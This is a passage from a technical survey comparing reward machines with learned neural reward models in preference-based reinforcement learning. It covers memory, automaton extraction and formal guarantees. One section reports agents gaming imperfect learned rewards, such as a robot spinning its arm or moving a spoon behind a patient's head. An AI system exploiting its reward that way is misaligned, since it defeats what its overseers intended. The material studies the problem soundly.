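The automaton must also track everything the learned reward depends on. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses an existing definition under which a reward machine is "perfect" if its state, the current observation and the action predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. In the example, a two-state machine for the key is perfect for the true reward, but not for a learned reward that also depends, by mistake,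 on how long the agent has spent near the treasure.

### Preference Transformer with a history-aware policy

In the main experiments with Preference Transformer, the reward depended on history but the agent saw only the current state. Kim and colleagues also tried giving the agent some history, and the scores fell.

| Tasks | Reward model | Current state only | With added history |
|---|---|---|---|
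| AntMaze | Transformer | 49.35 | 37.79 |
| AntMaze | LSTM | 24.29 | 19.96 |
| Locomotion | Transformer | 83.72 | 76.91 |
| Locomotion | LSTM | 70.98 | 51.92 |

Kim and colleagues suspect the learning algorithm, IQL. Its designers assumed a Markovian setting and tuned all its hyperparameters for one, and Kim and colleagues kept those values.

The added history was also minimal, consisting only of the reward that the model had predicted for the previous step. In the key-and-treasure example, that reward would not help an agent that has just returned to the hall from its first room, because it is 0 whether the agent was in the key room or in the treasure room without the key.

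With the transformer's rewards, the score fell on all four AntMaze datasets. The average locomotion score also fell, but only because hopper-medium-replay dropped from 84.54 to 55.77, and the earlier comparisons showed that results on that dataset vary widely between runs. The average over the other three locomotion datasets rose slightly, from 83.5 to 84.0. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a proper memory would do for an agent. The locomotion tasks may not need memory, since agents without it almost matched the scores of agents trained on the true task reward.

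### How well agents remember

Other researchers have tested agents with real memories, though with rewards from the environment rather than from a learned model. In *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs*, Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) turned string recognition into a task for an agent. The agent reads one symbol per step, then accepts or rejects the string and earns a reward if it is right. An agent that can solve all such tasks can recognise every regular language, so transformers' limits in recognising these languages also apply to agents that use them as memory.

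On parity, the light-switch problem, an LSTM and a simpler linear recurrent network (LRU) both learned to track whether the count was odd or even. The transformer's internal state mostly reflected the current symbol. The transformer had to work out the answer from the whole string at the end, and it earned less reward.

Lu and colleagues also hid either the positions or the velocities in four simulated walking tasks, which gave eight tests. The LRU averaged 88.2, the LSTM 74.6 and the transformer 39.3. The three did about equally well when nothing was hidden, so the transformer struggled specifically to recover the missing information. It still beat the LSTM on three of the eight tests, including both with a four-legged robot that the LSTM barely learned to control (7.4 and 5.7).

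The ranking changed on tasks where the agent only had to recall something from long ago, such as a key. The transformer did about as well as the LRU on these tasks and much better than the LSTM. Following a switch, by contrast, requires constant updating. The best memory for an agent therefore depends on the temporal rule, which the designer of a monolithic model may not know.

In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built tasks that let them adjust how much an agent has to remember. In one group of tasks, each observation is a function of the previous k observations, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for predicting which range the next observation will fall in. Returns fell as k grew, with several kinds of memory and two learning algorithms.

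An agent must also encounter the facts it needs to remember. In one of Malegaonkar and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to follow an invisible path across a grid, and stepping off the path resets its position. With a reward only at the goal, agents with five kinds of memory network succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes, compared with 6% for an agent without memory. When the researchers added a bonus for making new observations within an episode, the best network's success rate rose to 63%, while the LSTM's rose only from 14% to 17% and the memoryless agent's fell to zero.

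In a second task, the agent had to look for an object near the start and use it to choose a direction at a distant junction. Adding the bonus raised the LSTM's accuracy from chance to 98%. Without the bonus, the LSTM had enough memory for the task but had not learned to look for the object.

A learned reward can help in a similar way by rewarding progress. When Malegaonkar and colleagues added a small reward for each step forward along the invisible path, RetNet, one of the newer networks, improved from 16% to 75% without any bonus. A reward model that rewards the agent as soon as it picks up the key, as RUDDER's might, could have the same effect.

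### The model and the agent add up rewards differently

Preference Transformer has another problem that no memory in the agent would fix. It fits the judge's choices with the weighted sum Σₜ wₜ r̂ₜ, but the agent receives the unweighted r̂ₜ at each step. The two can disagree about which behaviour is better, as in these two-step segments:

| Segment | Rewards | Weights | Weighted sum | Plain sum |
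|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4, 0 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.4 | 4 |
| D | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 |

The model predicts that the judge will prefer D with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 0.65. An agent trained on the rewards would prefer C, which earns it twice as much reward as D.

The formulas allow this reversal, but Kim and colleagues did not check whether it happens in practice. Their agents' high scores suggest that it did little harm on most of their benchmarks. The LSTM they tested can't have this problem, because it predicts preferences from the plain sum.

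Multiplying each reward by its weight would not easily fix the problem, because a step's weight depends on what happens later in the segment, which is unknown while the agent is acting. Recorded data include the later steps, but a step in the middle of a long recording belongs to 100 different 100-step segments and may have a different weight in each. Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in reinforcement learning to future work.

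A later paper, *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024), removes the weights by replacing Preference Transformer's final attention layer with two small networks that predict the mean and uncertainty of each reward. The change was meant to make the model less sensitive to wrong labels. The average success rate rose from 71.2% to 78.1% with labels transferred from other tasks, about a quarter of which were wrong. Since the new model also accounts for uncertainty, this doesn't show whether removing the weights helped.

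### A key that drops out of the window

To compute a reward for training the agent, Preference Transformer takes the current step and the 99 steps before it as input. If the agent picks up the key at step 10, that pickup is still in this 100-step window at step 109. At step 110, the window starts at step 11, so the model has to score the treasure without the pickup in its input.

An agent trained on such a reward could learn to go back for the key every 100 steps, even though no judge asked for that. It would also have to remember how long ago it last visited the key room, rather than whether it has the key.

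Extending the window would not be enough, because the judges compared segments of 100 steps. No label shows what the treasure is worth when the agent picked up the key 150 steps earlier. An LSTM that reads the whole episode has no fixed cut-off, but it would also have to generalise to histories longer than those it was trained on.

### Labels that leave the step rewards open

Even perfect scores for complete trajectories determine only the total reward, not how much each step should receive. For a trajectory with T steps, take any numbers c₀, c₁, ..., c_T that begin and end with 0, and set

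new rₜ = rₜ + cₜ − cₜ₋₁.

The added terms cancel over the trajectory. For trajectory A, the rewards 0, 0, 0, 1 can become RUDDER's 1, 0, 0, 0 or 3, −2, 0, 0. All three sequences have a return of 1, so the squared error on scores and the Bradley-Terry probabilities stay the same.

Some shifts of this kind are harmless. Malegaonkar and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward never changes which policy is best, whatever function of the state Φ is. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes the intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are discounted and summed. But the labels don't restrict a network's shifts to this form. For example, the rewards 3, −2, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1 both sum to 1, but with γ = 0.9 their discounted totals are 1.2 and 0.73. If the agent can end the episode after the first step, it can also keep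 the 3 and avoid the −2.

Comparisons between segments of equal length also cannot detect a constant added to every reward. In a task that ends when the robot falls over, a large positive constant encourages the robot to stay upright without doing anything useful, while a large negative one encourages it to fall as soon as possible.

Moving rewards between steps can also slow learning even when the best policy stays the same. Wang and colleagues delayed every reward by a fixed number of steps and gave the agent any remaining rewards at the end of the episode. In a task where the agent classified the current observation, longer delays led to lower returns. But in a pole-balancing task, returns did not fall steadily as the delay grew, and agents with memory still learned a nearly optimal policy.

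Small errors in a reward can make an agent fail completely. In the invisible-path task, Malegaonkar and colleagues subtracted 1/128 of a point for every step off the path, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. This penalty doesn't affect the best policy, which never leaves the path. But every agent's success rate fell to zero, because the agents learned to stay on known safe tiles until time ran out. The bonus for new observations restored the best networks to roughly their previous success rates. A learned reward could contain an error this small and still have an excellent test score.

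### Agents that exploit the learned reward

An agent in training tends to seek out situations where the reward model overestimates its behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues studied this with three simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They trained Markovian reward networks on 52,326 comparisons per task, labelled by the true reward, and then trained agents on the learned rewards. In the table, test accuracy is the share of new comparisons that the reward network predicted correctly.

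| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On each task, the agent trained on the learned reward did learn to optimize it, earning more of that reward than the agent trained on the true reward did. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it as fast as it could. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the agent reached speeds outside that data.

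The feeding robot moved its spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Almost all the training trajectories had approached the mouth from the front, so a reward for moving further in that direction fitted them nearly as well as a reward for getting closer to the mouth. Tien and colleagues call it causal confusion when a model relies on something that usually accompanies what the judge wants. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so agents learn to run right instead of looking for the coin.

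Hiding relevant information from the reward model made the problem worse. The feeding success rate was 4.0% when the model's input omitted the food on the spoon, compared with 97.3% when it included everything relevant. An agent with the same restricted input but the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, so only the reward model needed the missing information. In the key-and-treasure example, the reward was perfect but the agent lacked information it needed.

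The scratching task comes closest to a temporal rule. A scratch counts only if the robot touches the itch far enough from its previous point of contact and without pressing too hard. The reward model received information about the previous step but failed to learn the rule, even with more data or a larger network. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a yes-or-no input for "scratched", which is a predicate like those a labelling function supplies to a reward machine.

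Tien and colleagues did not test reward models with a longer memory. Such a model can represent a past cause, but it can also learn the wrong cause in more ways, because elapsed time and every earlier position become possible clues. The Key model that treated a long stay near the treasure as a sign of having the key made this kind of mistake.

One possible remedy is to penalise the agent for straying from the behaviour in the training data, but when Tien and colleagues tried this, the agents exploited the combined reward and did even worse. Asking judges about the agent's new behaviour is more promising, since a judge who saw the spinning arm would presumably mark it down. Kim and colleagues did this for the double backflip, but not for their benchmark agents. Those agents learned offline, with an algorithm that discourages actions unlike the recorded ones, so their high scores are weak evidence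 of how an agent would behave if it could explore freely.

Video reward models face the same risk. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) warns that an agent can exploit even small errors in a vision-language reward. Accuracy on recorded clips may not reveal these errors, because the agent can produce clips unlike any in the test. *SOLE-R1* (2026) therefore treats resistance to exploitation as a separate hypothesis from offline accuracy, and *CriticHack* (2026) evaluates visual rewards while robot policies optimise them. For a temporal rule, such a test would involve training an agent on the learned reward and counting how often it goes to the treasure without the key.

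## Can anyone read the rule that the model has learned?

Tien and colleagues could tell that their robots were exploiting the learned rewards because they had the true rewards to check against. With a human judge, there are no true rewards to check against, so it would help if someone could read the reward model before an agent trains on it. Ideally, the reader would learn the rule and which trajectories it scores wrongly, and could then correct the faulty part without changing the rest.

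### What a three-state machine offers

One example is the stricter reward machine for the key and the treasure, in which touching the treasure without the key spoils the episode. Each table cell gives the next machine state and the reward.

| Machine state | At the key | At the treasure | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no key yet) | u₁, 0 | u₂, 0 | u₀, 0 |
| u₁ (has the key) | u₁, 0 | u₁, 1 | u₁, 0 |
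| u₂ (spoiled) | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 |

The rule is that every visit to the treasure earns 1, provided the agent fetched the key before first touching the treasure.

Suppose the judge actually wanted the lenient rule, under which visiting the treasure early does no harm. Running the strict and lenient machines side by side shows that they disagree on the sequence treasure, key, treasure. The two machines have at most 3 × 2 = 6 combinations of states, so a search through all of them will find any disagreement.

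Changing a single cell corrects the machine. If "at the treasure" in the first row leads to u₀ instead of u₂, the machine follows the lenient rule, and the rewards stay the same for every trajectory that reaches the key first.

A monolithic model has no such table. Its rule is somewhere in its weights, and retraining the network to fix one mistake can change its rewards on any input. Researchers have tried several indirect ways to read the rule.

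### Attention weights

Preference Transformer's step weights may help show what rule the model has learned, because they determine how much each step counts towards a segment's score. Kim and colleagues plotted the weights and rewards for two AntMaze segments. In the successful one, the weight spikes when the ant turns right towards the goal, and the reward rises as the ant gets closer. In the failed one, the ant struggles in a corner and then flips over. The weight spikes at the flip, and the reward stays low throughout. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model identifies critical events.

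Researchers in language processing have long disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), found that they could often give a text classifier very different attention weights with hardly any change in its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this test chooses new weights separately for each input, whereas a real model uses the same parameters to produce its weights for every input. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

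Preference Transformer has some of the same freedom, since only the product of weight and reward enters the score. For example, the steps of a two-step segment contribute 1 and 2 whether the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 with rewards of 2 and 4, or 0.25 and 0.75 with rewards of 4 and 2.67. The weights spike at the second step only in the second version, but the predicted preference is the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply applies here too, because one network has to fit all the labelled segments at once. Two plotted segments and some videos don't show how much freedom is left.

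A more basic problem for temporal rules is that the weights show which steps count, but not why a step's reward was high or low. Of the two hand-built solutions for the key and the treasure, the one with the correct rule has flat weights, and the one with no memory has a large spike at the last step. Someone looking for signs that the model had learned the order of events might well pick the solution with no memory.

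Changing the history is a better test than inspecting the weights. If the treasure's reward disappears when a wait in the hall replaces the visit to the key room, the reward depends on that visit.

### Hidden states and probes

Early and colleagues did something similar with hand-written probe trajectories, and one of these revealed the memory that drifted towards "has the key". They could see the drift because the hidden states had only two dimensions.

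With more dimensions, a plot can hide the memory. Suppose the hidden state has 50 numbers, and fetching the key changes one of them by 0.1, while the agent's position changes several others by 1 or more. A standard projection onto the two directions of greatest variation will show the position but almost no trace of the key. Fetching the key may still determine the reward, because the next layer can multiply that one number by 100.

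Probes work at any size but test only what their author thought of. Even short trajectories allow far too many probes to write by hand, so a systematic way of choosing them would help.

### Extracting an automaton with L\*

Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987) learns a finite automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. In a membership query, the algorithm submits a string and is told whether it satisfies the rule. In an equivalence query, it submits a proposed automaton and is told whether that automaton is right about every string, with a counterexample if it isn't. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a trained recurrent network to answer the queries, so the automaton that L\* learns describes the network.

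Suppose a network has learned to accept a string if the agent reaches the treasure after the key. As before, each step is k (key), t (treasure) or n (elsewhere). L\* starts by querying the network on the empty string and the three one-step strings. The network rejects all four, so L\* first proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything.

The string kt is a counterexample because the network accepts it. L\* therefore checks whether the network accepts each string it has collected when t is added to the end. The network accepts kt but not t alone, so k and the empty string need different states. L\* then extends each new state by each of the three events and finds one more state, kt. All other extensions behave like a state it already has.

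| Events so far | Accepted if the string ends here? | Accepted if t comes next? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| k | no | yes |
| k, t | yes | yes |

The three rows are the states "no key", "has the key" and "done". L\* needed 17 different membership queries and one counterexample to find them.

A network can easily answer a membership query by classifying the string, but equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by dividing the space of hidden states into regions and treating each region as a state of a second, rougher automaton. They then explore this automaton and the proposed one in parallel, starting with the shortest strings.

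If the network and the proposed automaton classify a string differently along the way, that string is a counterexample. Two strings may also end in the same region but in different states of the proposed automaton. Some continuation must then lead to acceptance from one of those states but not from the other. Weiss and colleagues add this continuation to both strings and run them through the network. If the network disagrees with the proposed automaton on either extended string, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the network distinguishes the two original strings, so the region was too large and they split it.

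Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement between the automaton and the network. But finding none does not prove that the two are equivalent.

The network with the leaky forget gate shows how a reader could get the wrong rule. Its memory of the key fades, so it accepts a treasure only within 11 steps of the key. The exact automaton for this behaviour has 13 states: one for "no key", 11 for the number of steps since the latest visit to the key, and one for "done". A reader would see a chain of states leading back to "no key" and realise that the memory expires. But the shortest string that separates this automaton from the correct one is a key, eleven steps elsewhere and a treasure. If the search stopped before reaching that string, the reader would get the correct three-state rule instead of the rule the network learned.

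### What extraction has found in recurrent networks

Weiss and colleagues first recovered the correct automaton from each network trained on the seven Tomita languages, in under two seconds per network. They then trained networks with 50 to 500 hidden numbers per layer on nine random languages, each with a ten-state automaton and three symbols. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. On average, the extracted automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. This agreement, called fidelity, measures how well the automaton describes the network, whether or not the network is right. An older method that divides each hidden number's range into equal intervals often produced more than 60,000 states for the same networks.

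The method also finds errors that ordinary testing misses. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses had perfect accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction showed that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

However, L\* extracted no readable rule from this network. After about three minutes it proposed an automaton with 134 states that classified the training strings little better than chance, and the next round ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues report that this is typical of networks that have failed to generalise, for which the method quickly finds several misclassified strings, builds a large automaton and times out.

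A network can also learn a sensible rule that no finite automaton can express. Weiss and colleagues trained networks to recognize balanced parentheses, which requires counting without limit. Each proposed automaton was correct up to some depth of nesting, and each counterexample raised that depth by one, up to eight. A network that checks whether the agent spent more time in zone A than in zone B would presumably produce a similar series, with each automaton tracking a slightly larger lead. Although no single automaton would express the full rule, a reader could guess it from the pattern.

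Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig note that a different learning algorithm, KV, suits such cases better because it adds states gradually and can stop early. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues also don't use the hidden state. They generate test strings from the proposed automaton and look only at the network's outputs, so the approach could in principle work with any architecture.

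### Extraction from transformers

A transformer doesn't carry a hidden state from step to step, so it isn't obvious what to divide into regions. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the activations just before the output layer. They reason that if a transformer tracks a rule correctly, these activations must contain the automaton's state. Another method from the same year first trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then applies Weiss and colleagues' method to that network. Adriaensen and Maene criticise this approach because the resulting automaton describes the recurrent network's states instead of the transformer's.

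They also extend L\* to Moore machines, automata that give each state an output label. The labels could be reward levels, which brings the method closer to reward models.

Their one-layer transformers learned from 10,000 strings, each 32 symbols long, and the test strings were 100 symbols long. For five of the seven languages, the extraction returned the target machine in all three runs. For a sixth language, which only requires the string to start with a 1, it returned the target machine in two of three runs.

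The seventh language was parity, which the transformers had not learned. They made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and their answers on long strings were no better than guessing. Yet in two of the three runs, the extraction returned the correct parity machine in less than a quarter of a second. Averaged over the runs, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers on only 49.6% of the last ten positions. A reader who saw the correct machine without this figure would conclude that the transformer had learned parity. The extraction had described the transformer's behaviour on short strings, much as in the example of the fading key.

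Extraction was more revealing when Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings that satisfied the rule, so the training data had no examples of what follows a violation. For the language of strings made up entirely of 1s, the extracted machines matched the transformers perfectly, but they lacked the state that an automaton enters at the first 0 and never leaves. On the test strings, the transformers got all of the last ten positions wrong. The missing state corresponds to u₂ in the strict reward machine, and a reward model trained mostly on successful demonstrations could also lack it. An extracted machine would make that gap easy to see.

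A transformer may be better described by a program than by an automaton. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small transformers into a programming language whose operations correspond to attention and the other parts of the network. The first translation is exact except for simplified normalisation layers, but it is far too long to read. They then remove everything that barely affects the output and replace learned matrices with standard operations where they can. They count the simplified program as a success if it gives the same answers as the transformer on at least 90% of inputs.

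A four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string was first translated into a program of 16,201,616 lines, which was eventually reduced to three lines. The final program counts each character and picks the one with the largest count. An automaton would need a separate state for every combination of counts to follow the same rule.

On formal languages, the method worked for 9 of the 14 transformers that handled longer strings correctly and for none of the 3 that didn't. Huang and colleagues treat the failures as informative, because a model without a general rule has no short program to find. For reward models, this means the method fails on the ones that most need inspection, although the failure is itself a warning.

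### From strings to robots

All of these experiments used clean symbols, but reward models for robots receive inputs such as raw positions or images. L\* has to try every possible next event in every state, which is impractical with so many possible inputs. One could define k as "any step in the key room", but the network's output may then depend on which of those steps the query uses. Early and colleagues' model of the Key task stored the agent's horizontal position along with the key, so two versions of the same string could lead to different rewards.

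*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem for agents with a recurrent memory. Because automata learning typically struggles with large sets of observations, the paper also trains a second network to imitate the agent's actions. This network's memory can hold only one of a fixed number of discrete values, and each value becomes a state in a finite controller. The same technique might work on a reward model if the second network imitated rewards instead of actions. The result would be readable only if each state stood for something a person recognises.

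Extraction also doesn't let the reader correct the network directly. Changing a cell in the extracted automaton leaves the network's weights unchanged. The reader can either use the edited automaton as the reward, which means giving up the monolithic model, or add the misclassified trajectories to the training data and hope that retraining fixes the whole class of errors.

### Decision trees

Bewley and Lecue proposed learning reward functions directly from comparisons as decision trees. Each branch tests one feature of the current step, such as whether the distance to the goal is below 2, and each leaf holds a reward. A trajectory's return is the sum of the leaf rewards its steps receive. A person can read each leaf as a short list of conditions and correct it by changing one number.

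This kind of tree tests only the current step, so it cannot tell trajectory A from trajectory B unless someone has supplied a feature that records whether the agent has the key.

One could instead train a tree to imitate an LSTM, with the LSTM's hidden numbers among the features. The tree might then give a reward of 1 for the treasure if hidden number 7 is above 0.4. This makes the reward function R readable, but not the memory update δ, which contains the temporal rule. The reader would still have to find out what makes hidden number 7 rise above 0.4.

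### How readable are automata?

An automaton can have the same weakness. The table for the key and the treasure is clear because everyone knows what "at the key" means. If a neural network decides from camera images whether the agent is at the key, the table doesn't show when that network is wrong. When the predicates are learned along with the automaton, as in Dewidar and Umili's method, they don't even have names. The transitions of DeepDFA, Umili and Capobianco's network that turns into an automaton, are just as easy to inspect, but "symbol 3 leads to state 2" means little until someone looks at the images that produce symbol 3.

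The other difficulty is size. The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) calls state machines intuitive and easy to understand, but warns that those with many states and transitions are hard for both people and computers to modify. *An $L^{\#}$ Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) gives the example of an online store with a bug that makes it crash. An automaton that accepts exactly the inputs leading to the crash has 20 states, many of which only track things like logging in and out. The paper gets a simpler automaton by letting some membership queries go unanswered, so that the learner can either accept or reject irrelevant inputs. Someone inspecting a reward model could likewise leave queries unanswered for trajectories that no agent can produce.

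### Can people check a formal rule?

Even a small rule with familiar predicates can be hard to check. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people rules for playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTLf with time limits and numerical conditions. For each rule, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it.

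Participants were right 45% of the time, when random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Whether they saw a formula, an English translation or a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong. Participants also tended to approve rules, and when a rule allowed losing plans, they were wrong more often than right. This is the most worrying kind of error if the rule is used as a reward, because an agent in training will tend to find any loophole the reader missed.

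Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic is easy for people to interpret. None had tested the claim on anyone but the authors. Hurley et al. (2024) ran a follow-up, also titled *STL*, to see whether active learning, a standard teaching method, would help. Accuracy was 65%, and active learning made no significant difference, with or without feedback.

Neither study included a network for comparison, so these results don't show whether a formal rule is easier to read than a network. The participants also had to do more than read a rule. They had to imagine every plan it allows, a task better left to a computer when the rule is a finite automaton. People do better with single cases. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), students and researchers with training in logic judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. According to Siu and colleagues'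 reanalysis, their accuracy was higher, but they had only two answers to choose from, and two of the three groups seemed to have more trouble spotting violations.

This suggests showing people trajectories instead of rules. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which the user labels example sequences and, where possible, answers questions in plain language. Each label rules out every candidate formula that disagrees with it, even when there are millions of candidates. For instance, a single label for the sequence "treasure, key, treasure" would distinguish the strict rule for the treasure from the lenient one.

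*CEDAR* (2026) reports how much human effort a related approach took in the video game Minecraft, where a person supplied counterexamples until the learned automaton matched the intended rule.

| Rule | Counterexamples | Automaton states |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep at night | 8 | 9 |
| Mine only at night | 5 | 5 |
| Stay in the windswept forest | 4 | 2 |

Supplying seventeen counterexamples for three rules is far less work than labelling thousands of trajectories, though the rule "sleep at night" already needs nine states. One of the paper's authors supplied the counterexamples, so it isn't known whether other people would have given the same ones. A single wrong counterexample can make the method learn the wrong rule.

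## Which guarantees does an automaton give that a learned network does not?

An automaton with hundreds of states may be as hard for a person to read as a network, but a computer can still prove properties of it. Some of these proofs cover trajectories of every length, which testing alone cannot do. All of these proofs depend on conditions, and several no longer hold when the automaton, the predicates or the environment's dynamics must be learned from data.

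### What follows from a correct automaton

An automaton fixes the meaning of a rule before any agent acts. The strict machine for the key and the treasure gives no reward after a visit to the treasure before the key, however long the episode lasts, and anyone can prove this from its transition table. This guarantee applies to the rule as written, which may differ from what its author wanted. In the capture-the-flag experiments, people often approved rules that allowed losing plans.

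Pairing the environment's state with the machine's state makes the reward Markovian, so the usual proofs about reinforcement learning apply again. Q-learning, for example, converges to the best policy if there are finitely many pairs and the agent keeps trying every action in each. An LSTM's hidden state also makes the LSTM's own reward Markovian, but it can take so many values that an agent would rarely see the same one twice, and Q-learning's convergence proof for finite tables no longer applies.

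If the environment's dynamics are known, a computer can also calculate how likely a policy is to satisfy the rule. Computer scientists call this model checking. Suppose the floor of the hall is slippery, so that an agent reaches the room it aimed for with probability 0.9 and the other room with probability 0.1. The agent heads for the key room until it has the key, then for the treasure room. Let x be its chance of success from the hall with the key, and y its chance from the hall without the key. With the key, a slip only leads back to the key room, so

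x = 0.9 + 0.1x, which gives x = 1.

Without the key, a slip leads to the treasure and spoils the episode under the strict rule, so

y = 0.9x + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Under the lenient rule, a slip only causes a delay. The equation becomes y = 0.9x + 0.1y, and y is 1. A model checker sets up one such equation for each pair of environment state and machine state, then solves them together.

This works because the machine merges histories. Twenty trips from the hall can go about a million different ways, but only the resulting machine state matters. An LSTM may end each of those histories with a different hidden state, so the number of equations multiplies with every step. Simulation can still estimate the success rate, and with 10,000 episodes the estimate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. But with a monolithic model, "success" means a high score from the network,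 which may not be what the judge meant.

### When the labels are wrong

All these results concern the labels and do not guarantee that the labels describe the world correctly. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines the probability of satisfying a formula as the probability that the labelled trajectory satisfies it, with the labelling function given as part of the specification.

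Even a low rate of labelling errors can leave an automaton in the wrong state if it has no transition out of that state. Suppose a camera-based labelling function wrongly reports "at the key" in 1% of images, with independent errors. Over 50 steps far from the key, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. After a false report, the automaton stays in "has the key" for the rest of the episode. A model checker that assumes perfect labels does not account for these errors, so the probability it calculates does not change.

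### When the dynamics are unknown

An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know the probabilities in the equations above. For tasks without a time limit, this can rule out any guarantee. Yang and colleagues studied when an algorithm is guaranteed to find, with high probability, a nearly optimal policy for a linear temporal logic (LTL) task after a finite number of interactions. LTL is the version of LTLf for infinite trajectories, and it can express that something eventually or never happens.

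The paper's central example has two possible environments. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The environments differ only in which action leads to the goal. An agent that always picks the right action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, but the chance of leaving the first state within N attempts is only 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in 100 million, a million attempts have a 99% chance of revealing nothing, and the agent has to guess which action is right.

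A guarantee would have to hold for every p, but for any fixed N, a small enough p breaks it. Yang and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every LTL formula that cannot be decided in a fixed number of steps, and that an algorithm can give the guarantee for all other formulas.

A time limit removes the problem because it makes rare events unimportant. If the agent has only 100 steps to reach the goal, even the right action succeeds about once in a million episodes, so a wrong guess barely lowers the chance of success. Knowing a lower limit on p also helps. If p is at least 0.01, 459 attempts are enough to find the answer with 99% probability.

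Researchers have tried to avoid this difficulty by converting formulas into automata that give ordinary rewards. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews these conversions and finds that each has extra settings, and that the best policy for the reward is the best policy for the formula only in a limit that the settings never reach. It also reports that other researchers used counterexamples in 2019 to show that the earliest conversion, from 2014, was not entirely correct.

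The obstacle comes from endless tasks in unknown environments and would remain if a network scored the trajectories, so none of this favours networks. Reward models trained on clips or fixed-length episodes avoid it by excluding endless tasks.

### A provably correct machine from comparisons

This section has so far assumed that someone supplies the automaton, but a learner can also recover it exactly from a judge's comparisons. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows this with REMAP, a variant of the L\* algorithm.

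A comparison shows which of two sequences is worth more, or that they tie, but not what either is worth. REMAP therefore fills L\*'s table with unknowns instead of values. If the judge says that "key" and "treasure" tie and that "key, treasure" beats both, the table contains an unknown a for the tied sequences and a larger unknown b for "key, treasure". REMAP merges unknowns that must be equal, so there are never more unknowns than possible rewards. A constraint solver then picks values that fit the comparisons. If the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 5, the solver may choose a = 0 and b = 1 when the correct values are a = 0 and b = 5. The judge corrects this by rejecting the proposed machine and giving the right value for a sequence the machine got wrong.

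Each rejected machine exposes either a missing state or a wrong or missing value, so the process must end. For a target machine with n states and v possible rewards, Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP proposes at most n + v − 1 machines and that the last one is the smallest correct machine. The three-state, accept-or-reject machine for "treasure after key" therefore needs at most four proposals. If no counterexample is longer than two steps, the judge has to rank at most 132 different sequences. That 132 is a worst case, and L\* needed only 17 queries in the same example.

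The proof requires a finite, known list of events and rewards, and a judge whose comparisons never contradict each other. The judge must also be able to say whether a proposed machine is right about every possible sequence. In the experiments, a program did this by comparing the proposed machine with the true one, which a human judge doesn't have.

Hsiung and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result in which the judge only tests each proposal on random sequences. For an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the first proposal needs 369 test sequences and the fourth needs 577, for a total of 1,893 across all four. In simulations of 14 tasks, the learned machines matched the true ones more often as the number of test sequences grew.

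A trained network can have this weaker guarantee too. If it classifies 299 fresh sequences without a mistake, its error rate on sequences of that kind is below 1%, with 95% confidence. REMAP's advantage is its exact guarantee, which also covers sequences that nobody would ever sample.

### Small average errors and large losses

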